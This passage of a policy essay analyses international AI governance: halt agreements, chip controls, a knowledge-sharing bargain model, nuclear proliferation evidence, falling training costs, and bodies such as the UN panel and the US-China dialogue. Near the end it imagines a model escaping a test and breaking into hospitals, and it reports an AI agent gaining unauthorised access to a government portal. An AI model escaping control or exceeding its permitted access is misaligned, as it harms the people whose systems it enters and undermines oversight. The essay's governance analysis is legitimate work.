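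Neither plan would stop its members from building more capable AI. Belfield even proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies train frontier models in a joint project. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, while O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could join.

MIRI's draft agreement would put pressure on outsiders only after the United States and China had halted. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members and could ban imports of AI services from them. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a reward, countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and the richer members would pay most of the early cost of monitoring.

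The draft also covers researchers who leave, an issue the two chip plans mostly omit. Fairly few people can advance frontier AI, so a few of them could make a great difference to a project abroad. Members would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, and those who stopped would get paid work in safer fields. A member that withdrew would have twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters. If it then raced for superintelligence, other states could sabotage or destroy the project.

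The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat a country that seeks a forbidden technology. North Korea is a discouraging example, because it has nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions from most of the world. The world has so far survived that failure, but the team itself says a single incautious superintelligence project could undo everyone else's restraint. To stop a government as determined as North Korea's, the draft would therefore depend on denying it chips for long enough and, if that failed, on sabotage or force.

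### Paying for restraint with knowledge

A newcomer might also stay out if it is offered something better than a small chance of winning. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a bargain between two states, in which the leader shares some of its knowledge and the laggard gives up the race. They had in mind the NPT's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build the bomb.

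In each period of the model, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a probability ν of producing a discovery and a probability φ of causing an accident, which lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Any discovery has a probability θ of being the breakthrough that ends the race, after which the winner gains τ in every period and the loser loses κ. Until then, an ordinary discovery is worth α per period to a state that has it alone, or α/2 to each state if both have it.

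Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. The leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, ν is 0.4, θ is 0.1, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4, and the expected loss from accidents caused by one state's research, φλ, is 0.25. If both states race, each expects to lose 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 per period to accidents. If only the leader does research, each expects to lose 0.25. The laggard also saves the 1 it would have spent on research, but gives up its chance of reaching the breakthrough first.

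Whether the leader and the laggard agree to the deal depends on how many discoveries separate them. A laggard that is one discovery behind thinks its chances are good enough to race. When the laggard is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to keep its discoveries to itself. Both prefer the deal only when the gap is exactly two, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect appears when the everyday benefits of AI are moderately large. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out even without a deal, and if they are very large, no gap prevents a race.

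High stakes can make a bargain easier, as long as the laggard is a real threat. When the harm from losing is 1 instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap between leader and laggard, because the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything.

Paying a laggard not to race sometimes works less well than sharing knowledge with it. A leader that paid cash would keep pulling ahead until the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and it could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research.

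This makes rewards hard to design. O'Keefe warns that a country might join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them, so the benefits should be of little use to a defector. But in the model, the leader keeps its word because the laggard can go back to racing. Access to an AI model over the internet suits the giver, who can switch it off at any time. A country that accepted it and dismantled its own programme would have only the giver's promise that the service would continue.

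Many countries would accept those terms because they have no realistic prospect of racing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends something similar, urging the US government to support useful AI applications abroad so that other countries feel less need for frontier computing power of their own. A rich state with plenty of energy and its own data centres would be harder to satisfy.

The model's bargain also leaves the leader free to continue to the breakthrough. In the model, the breakthrough is a prize for the winner, and accidents happen on the way to it. If superintelligence is likely to escape its maker's control, the bargain removes one competitor without reducing the main danger. It would fit better alongside a halt, although a leader that had stopped making discoveries would eventually run out of older ones to share.

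### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

Sharing technology could backfire if it taught the recipient how to build the dangerous version. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested this on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually to acquire them, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that sounds harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

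Brown and Kaplow (2014) found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* that countries receiving technical aid from the IAEA itself on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. This is awkward for anyone who wants to copy the agency, which was also supposed to prevent the spread of weapons. Neither study can fully rule out the reverse explanation, that governments already interested in the bomb were more likely to ask for help.

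Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries running or building nuclear power reactors were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than countries that weren't. Among countries that did pursue them, having an energy programme did not make success significantly more likely. The analysis covered 1954 to 2000, according to *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017). More than 15 countries have sought nuclear weapons since the first power reactor opened, and only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began after starting an energy programme.

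Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks they also make it politically harder. A country with an energy programme buys equipment abroad, employs known scientists and usually admits inspectors, so foreign governments have more chances to discover a secret weapons project. It also has more to lose from sanctions, which could cripple its power stations. These restraints exist largely because governments, above all the American one, feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb and took steps to prevent it.

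These findings can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow, counted nuclear help received, much of which went to countries without power reactors. Miller studied what happened once a country had a nuclear energy industry that foreigners could monitor and punish. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann also found NPT members less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most of the main suppliers began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements, and the prospect of help persuaded some states to sign. Help seems to be safer when recipients commit to non-proliferation, accept inspections and continue to depend on the supplier.

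For AI, that favours renting out supervised computing power over giving away chips, weights or training methods. Even supervised access would teach local engineers something, and useful AI is closer to dangerous AI than a power station is to a bomb. Countries can also become less dependent on their supplier. A Belfer Center policy brief on Miller's research warns that the United States has less power to enforce non-proliferation as its share of the nuclear market declines. The same would happen with AI if countries could get good chips elsewhere.

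### Cheaper training and published models

The rising cost of training the best model helps keep newcomers out. Belfield put this cost at $10 million to $100 million in 2024, counting only the share of the hardware's cost that a single run uses up, and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. But the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability has been falling, and this second cost is the one that would matter after a halt, because the best models would no longer be improving.

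Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared language models published between 2012 and 2023 by how well each predicted text and how much computing its training had used. They estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

One later case fits the estimate well. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twenty-one months later, at one halving every eight months, an equally good model should have needed

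2 × 10²⁵ × 2^(−21/8) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is almost exactly what DeepSeek used for V3, which came out that December and did at least as well on most tests. DeepSeek's technical report put the computing cost of the final training at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

Chip controls would gradually weaken as the compute needed to train a dangerous model fell. Suppose such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a newcomer is willing to spend 100 days on it. At the speed MIRI's team assumes for an H100, the newcomer needs about 11,700 chips. The table shows how many chips it would need to train the same model later.

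| Time for the computing requirement to halve | H100s needed now | In two years | In four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 11,700 | 3,600 | 1,100 |
| 8 months | 11,700 | 1,500 | 180 |
| 5 months | 11,700 | 420 | 15 |

On the middle estimate, the newcomer's project would shrink within about two years from a size that MIRI's team thinks intelligence services can probably find to one they might miss. After four years, its chips would cost less than $6 million at 2025 prices. On the fastest estimate, the project would by then need fewer chips than the draft's threshold of 16.

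The middle row is probably too pessimistic for a world with a halt. Past improvements came from thousands of researchers who had plenty of chips and read one another's papers, and MIRI's draft would restrict that research as well as training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that better methods could eventually cancel out the coalition's computing advantage, but thinks a state with few chips would need many years to find them. Without limits on research, AI systems that help design their successors could make the fall faster than before 2023.

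Newcomers can also start from published models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two other coding tests. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral, a French company, had published a model with a trillion parameters. Because American, Chinese and European companies all release weights, a ban on releases in one country would achieve little.

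Somebody who starts from published weights can skip the most expensive part of building a model. To account for this, MIRI's draft bans further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new ones. But sixteen H100s could do that much computing in 73 days, and their owner would not have to declare them, so the illegal training would probably go unnoticed.

Published weights also reduce what a leader can offer. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard stays out of the race in exchange for knowledge it could not otherwise get. If a company posts comparable knowledge online, the laggard can take it and race anyway.

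Developers who build on a published model start some way behind the leaders and still need a great deal of computing power to overtake them. While the race continues, most of them will stay behind. They would become much more dangerous after a halt, because each improvement in method would bring them closer to leaders who had stopped.

### When the leaders have not stopped

Keeping a third country out of the race in 2026 would do little to delay superintelligence, because the companies most likely to build it are American or Chinese and already have their chips. It might prevent an extra source of accidents, and any later agreement would involve fewer parties. Those gains are worthwhile, but restraining the leaders would delay superintelligence far more.

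Demands for restraint also sound different when they come from a state that is still racing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition of democracies that would keep chips from its adversaries and coordinate safety rules among its members. He hoped that the whole world would eventually join, but he also wanted the coalition to leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments. He compared a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. CNAS recommends security measures for data centres in the Gulf partly so that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia do not overtake the United States in computing power.

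There may be good reasons for both policies, but a government subject to them can't easily tell a safety rule from one that protects someone else's lead, because either would deny it the same chips. The nuclear powers at least promised in the NPT to negotiate towards disarmament. Tegmark's plan for the United States and China to jointly press other countries to accept limits is more persuasive on this point, because both would already have accepted the same limits.

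Access to American technology may still be attractive enough to overcome the resentment. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January. But neither country was close to having a frontier programme, and giving one up is much harder than joining a framework.

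Great powers could jointly press newcomers without halting their own race. In the 1960s the superpowers agreed that no other country should have nuclear weapons while they went on building thousands more. The United States and China could likewise agree to track chips and refuse them to reckless newcomers, and MIRI's own staged plan puts hardware tracking well before any limits. This is harder than in the 1960s because each side now gains influence by spreading its technology. Chinese companies publish strong models, and a country that the United States cut off could turn to China.

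The American chip controls on China make an agreement between the two governments about newcomers less likely over time. The controls slow China down, but they also give it a strong reason to develop its own chips. If it succeeds before the two governments agree, the United States will no longer be able to keep chips from a third country without China's help, and China would lose customers by helping.

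## What have international AI bodies achieved without a halt?

International AI bodies have gathered evidence, compared ways of testing models and brought rival governments to the same meetings. None is known to have made a company or a state delay, change or abandon an AI system. Their record is a limited test of what such bodies can do, because most are very new and none has a mandate to restrain anyone. But it shows how much governments have been willing to share while the race continues.

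The table draws largely on *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing that also summarises a closed meeting of officials and experts.

| Body | Members | Task | Access to frontier models or data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from all UN regions | Annual reports on the evidence, for three years | Whatever developers and governments choose to share |
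| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discussion, with one more session due in May 2027 | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | Common methods for measuring and testing AI | Through members' own arrangements with companies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none of them Western | Cooperation on AI development | None announced |
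| US-China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Exchanging views and warnings | None announced |

None of these bodies can enter a data centre without permission.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue after its members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. They presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the dialogue's opening session.

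According to the report, governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel found that the software work AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe harm to users' mental health. The two chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

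That choice probably makes the panel more useful as a shared source for Washington and Beijing. It also means no government has to say whether it accepts the panel's advice.

An annual report is slow for this subject. In the ten months between the first and second sessions of the dialogue, the work that agents can handle would grow roughly threefold to sixfold at the panel's own rates, and about sevenfold at the rate METR estimated in November. The panel will publish shorter briefs in between, but they will cover the environment, child safety and how well existing rules work. A brief every few months on what the newest models can do would be more useful to anyone deciding whether to halt the race.

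The dialogue was the first international forum on AI in which every UN member state took part alongside companies, scientists and campaigners. Its organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the chips, skills and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. So if all 193 governments designed an agency today, many would want it to spread AI before restraining anyone.

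The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. At the closed meeting two weeks later, several participants were fairly pleased. They thought that the panel had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety, and that poorer countries had their first real chance to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific.

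On 23 September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council's ambassadors on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The Council can impose binding measures, but this was only a briefing, and the United States and China can each veto such measures.

### The network of safety institutes

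An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a network of these institutes. China was not among the founders. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) notes that the network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

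Its first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, which required no special access because Meta had already published the model's weights. The testers learned how far their results differed when they ran the same tests. Institutes that have tested unreleased models did so under their own agreements with the companies. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. By May 2026, the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

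The network's access depends on what its members can arrange at home, and the American arrangements are changing. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and uses a classified process to decide which models it covers. The standards agency that houses the American institute gets only a consulting role. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the institute's testers will benefit from the new access. If the security agencies keep the results to themselves, foreign institutes may learn less about American models even though the US government sees more of them.

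The network is still the closest thing to a technical core for a future agency. A halt or slowdown would require inspectors in different countries to get the same result when they test the same model, and the network's members are practising this. But no Chinese testers take part, and any joint limit would need their agreement.

### China's organisation and its American counterpart

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and Shanghai is its likely headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to innovate together and build AI of their own. In this respect it resembles the IAEA in the late 1950s, when the agency's staff had nothing to inspect and so gave technical assistance instead.

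Participants in the Brookings meeting said that few of the signatories were high-level, that most were large emerging economies, and that hardly any were African. They called the launch more about optics than commitments, and suggested that China had so far helped other countries mainly by publishing models that anyone can use. These remarks were anonymous, so it is hard to know how much rivalry influenced them, and the organisation is only months old and has had little time to do anything. But nothing announced so far would let it examine a Chinese laboratory or tell one to wait.

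The Chinese government says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, repeated this on 28 September when a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with the United States would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A separate organisation in Shanghai is somewhat at odds with that position, though China could use it for development projects and leave safety rules to the UN.

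The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, but its declaration is not binding, and several participants in the Brookings meeting questioned what it had to offer. The State Department planned three agreements, worth between $1 million and $50 million each, to build a system that records where shipments of chips and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs. A pilot would start with Panama's ports. The system is meant to make trade faster and safer, but the same kind of records could help an agency find out where AI chips have gone. The project might therefore do more for later verification than many of the meetings about safety. However, China would have little reason to trust the records, because the United States would run the system.

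### The US-China dialogue

The bodies described so far either leave out the United States, China or both, or impose no obligations on either country. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 at least brings together the two governments that would have to agree to a halt.

The US-China AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Scott Bessent in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed AI as well as trade, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The summit there had ended without a formal AI agreement when Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) published *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September. Late that night, the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

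ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". They describe the same arrangement, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text does not use it. In Xinhua's account of the November meeting in Shenzhen, Xi talks about AI and Trump about super intelligence.

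So the American title does not show that superintelligence is the dialogue's subject. The two governments might raise it, since the dialogue covers the "risks and benefits" of AI. But Bessent said he expected something more modest from the dialogue on 10 November. In ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he lists exchanging good practice for testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command of the technology, but does not list a slowdown.

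The next exchange was due "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text and "by November 2026" according to the American one. It is unclear whether it took place. It is also unclear whether the September talks counted as the first session. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, treats them as the first, but on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first session would be. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, gave no date and suggested asking the responsible department, according to the Chinese news item *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (华尔街见闻).

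Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which may have meant that officials would hold a session there or only that Trump and Xi would discuss AI. The two leaders did discuss AI on 19 November, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the dialogue. The two governments were more open about trade. On the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry announced that a new Board of Trade had first met on 13 November, by video, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Officials may have talked about AI in private, but they have not announced any result.

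If the leaders' own conversation was the promised exchange, it produced a shared interest in guardrails, which they did not define, and a statement that humans should be involved in major military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The understanding builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement is progress because it covers more kinds of operation, but outsiders cannot check whether either army obeys it.

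The incident channel is also unfinished. The governments have not said which incidents are serious enough to report, as Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 17 November they had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

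These details determine whether the channel would work in an emergency. Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes from a test and starts breaking into American hospitals. The official on duty in Beijing would have to choose quickly between warning Washington and hiding an embarrassing mistake. If the rules covered any escaped model, the official could report it without asking anyone's permission. Otherwise, the official might have to wait for approval from people who would prefer not to send the warning, and meanwhile the Americans might think the attack was deliberate.

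A working channel would reduce that danger, and the two governments could finish it without agreeing on any limit. It would probably do little to slow the race. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and their combined nuclear arsenals kept growing for about two more decades.

Trump's statements suggest he sees no conflict between talking to China and racing it. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The dialogue was announced the next day. He has also said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute,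 told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Effects on laws and companies

The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest example of an international body affecting a government's decisions. Governments commissioned it from a large group of experts led by Bengio after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The report sorts dangers into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Participants in the Brookings meeting said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law and guide Chinese work on tracking risks. According to the meeting's summary, the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 also draw partly on the report.

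If Chinese and Californian officials sort incidents in similar ways, China and the United States will find it easier to compare records and eventually to settle what counts as a warning sign, which matters for a future agreement. The evidence is second-hand, though, and it concerns which risks officials watch for. Companies can keep increasing those risks even when their government tracks them carefully.

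The decisions that did slow AI companies came from outside international bodies. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down because of the speed of progress and the attack on Hugging Face. National governments have more direct power. Tanner and colleagues mention that the US government put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which left many of Pax Silica's signatories wanting reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. No international body has done anything comparable. This partly supports the domestic-first view, since a government with legal authority over a company could hold back its model without a treaty. The episode also shows why other countries might want a say in such decisions.

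The record therefore supports the agreement-first view on restraint so far, but it is weaker evidence that an early agency would be useless. Nobody has asked the UN panel to limit anything, so its failure to do so reveals little about a body with a stronger mandate. A better test of the institution-first view is whether the existing bodies have made an agreement more likely. Shared categories of risk and a planned incident channel are small signs that they could. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, more than four months after the UN panel's warnings became public.

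### Could other countries start without Washington and Beijing?

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist, think the world should stop waiting for the United States and China. Both were involved in the work of the advisory body on AI that Guterres convened in 2023. Chesterman and Hall propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency started by a coalition of willing states, scientists, campaigners and companies. They think the Gulf states and several European and Asian countries, including Britain, Germany, India, Japan and Singapore, have the interest and ability to begin. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run, but argue that neither should be able to hold the process "hostage at the outset".

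They argue that AI is advancing faster than governments can pass laws or hire regulators, and that a universal treaty would need unanimous agreement, which may never come. They also argue that most countries cannot regulate frontier AI by themselves and will end up importing rules and tools they had no say in designing. A joint agency could pool expertise, and its founders could admit more members as it earned trust.

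The agency would maintain a base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments train regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. Most of these tasks are useful before any halt, and the existing network of institutes could supply some of the staff and methods.

The main objection is that such an agency could not inspect the places where superintelligence is most likely to be built. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. If every other country joined and opened all its sites on that list, inspectors would see only about a tenth of that computing power. These figures are rough, and they may not be independent of the catalogue by Pilz and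 colleagues, which gives matching shares but covered only a minority of the world's AI computing. But even if the other countries' true share were two or three times as large, the agency still could not inspect most of the computing.

Chesterman and Hall answer part of this objection by describing the problem as a conflict between public authority and private power more than one between East and West. In their view, all governments struggle to oversee technology that companies control. That fairly describes how many governments feel, but some have more power over these companies than others. Washington can order an American company to hand over its records or hold back a model, while Singapore can only refuse to let the company do business there.

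Middle powers have some leverage. Google DeepMind is based in London, so British law applies to many of its researchers, though not to most of the chips they use. Dutch and South Korean companies make equipment and memory that advanced AI chips depend on. A coalition could offer continued supply in return for inspections, a much tougher bargain than the one Chesterman and Hall propose. But governments would find such a bargain hard to make. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, and a country that wants reassurance about its access to American models will hesitate to threaten American companies. Some firms are already turning to Chinese models where American ones are less available or more expensive, which may make them less dependent on Washington but makes them newly dependent on Beijing.

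The history of the nuclear test ban is somewhat encouraging for middle powers. Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed the group of seismologists that spent twenty years preparing to monitor underground tests. But the group worked because American and Soviet scientists joined it. Swedish instruments could also detect foreign tests from home, an advantage that AI inspectors lack.

Incidents are the nearest equivalent in AI, because their effects cross borders. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Australia is not part of the channel between Washington and Beijing, but it can examine its own computers and tell other governments what happened without permission from OpenAI or the White House. An agency founded by middle powers could start by collecting such reports, checking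 them and looking for patterns. It would learn about models already operating outside the companies, but would still depend on others to learn what the companies were building next.
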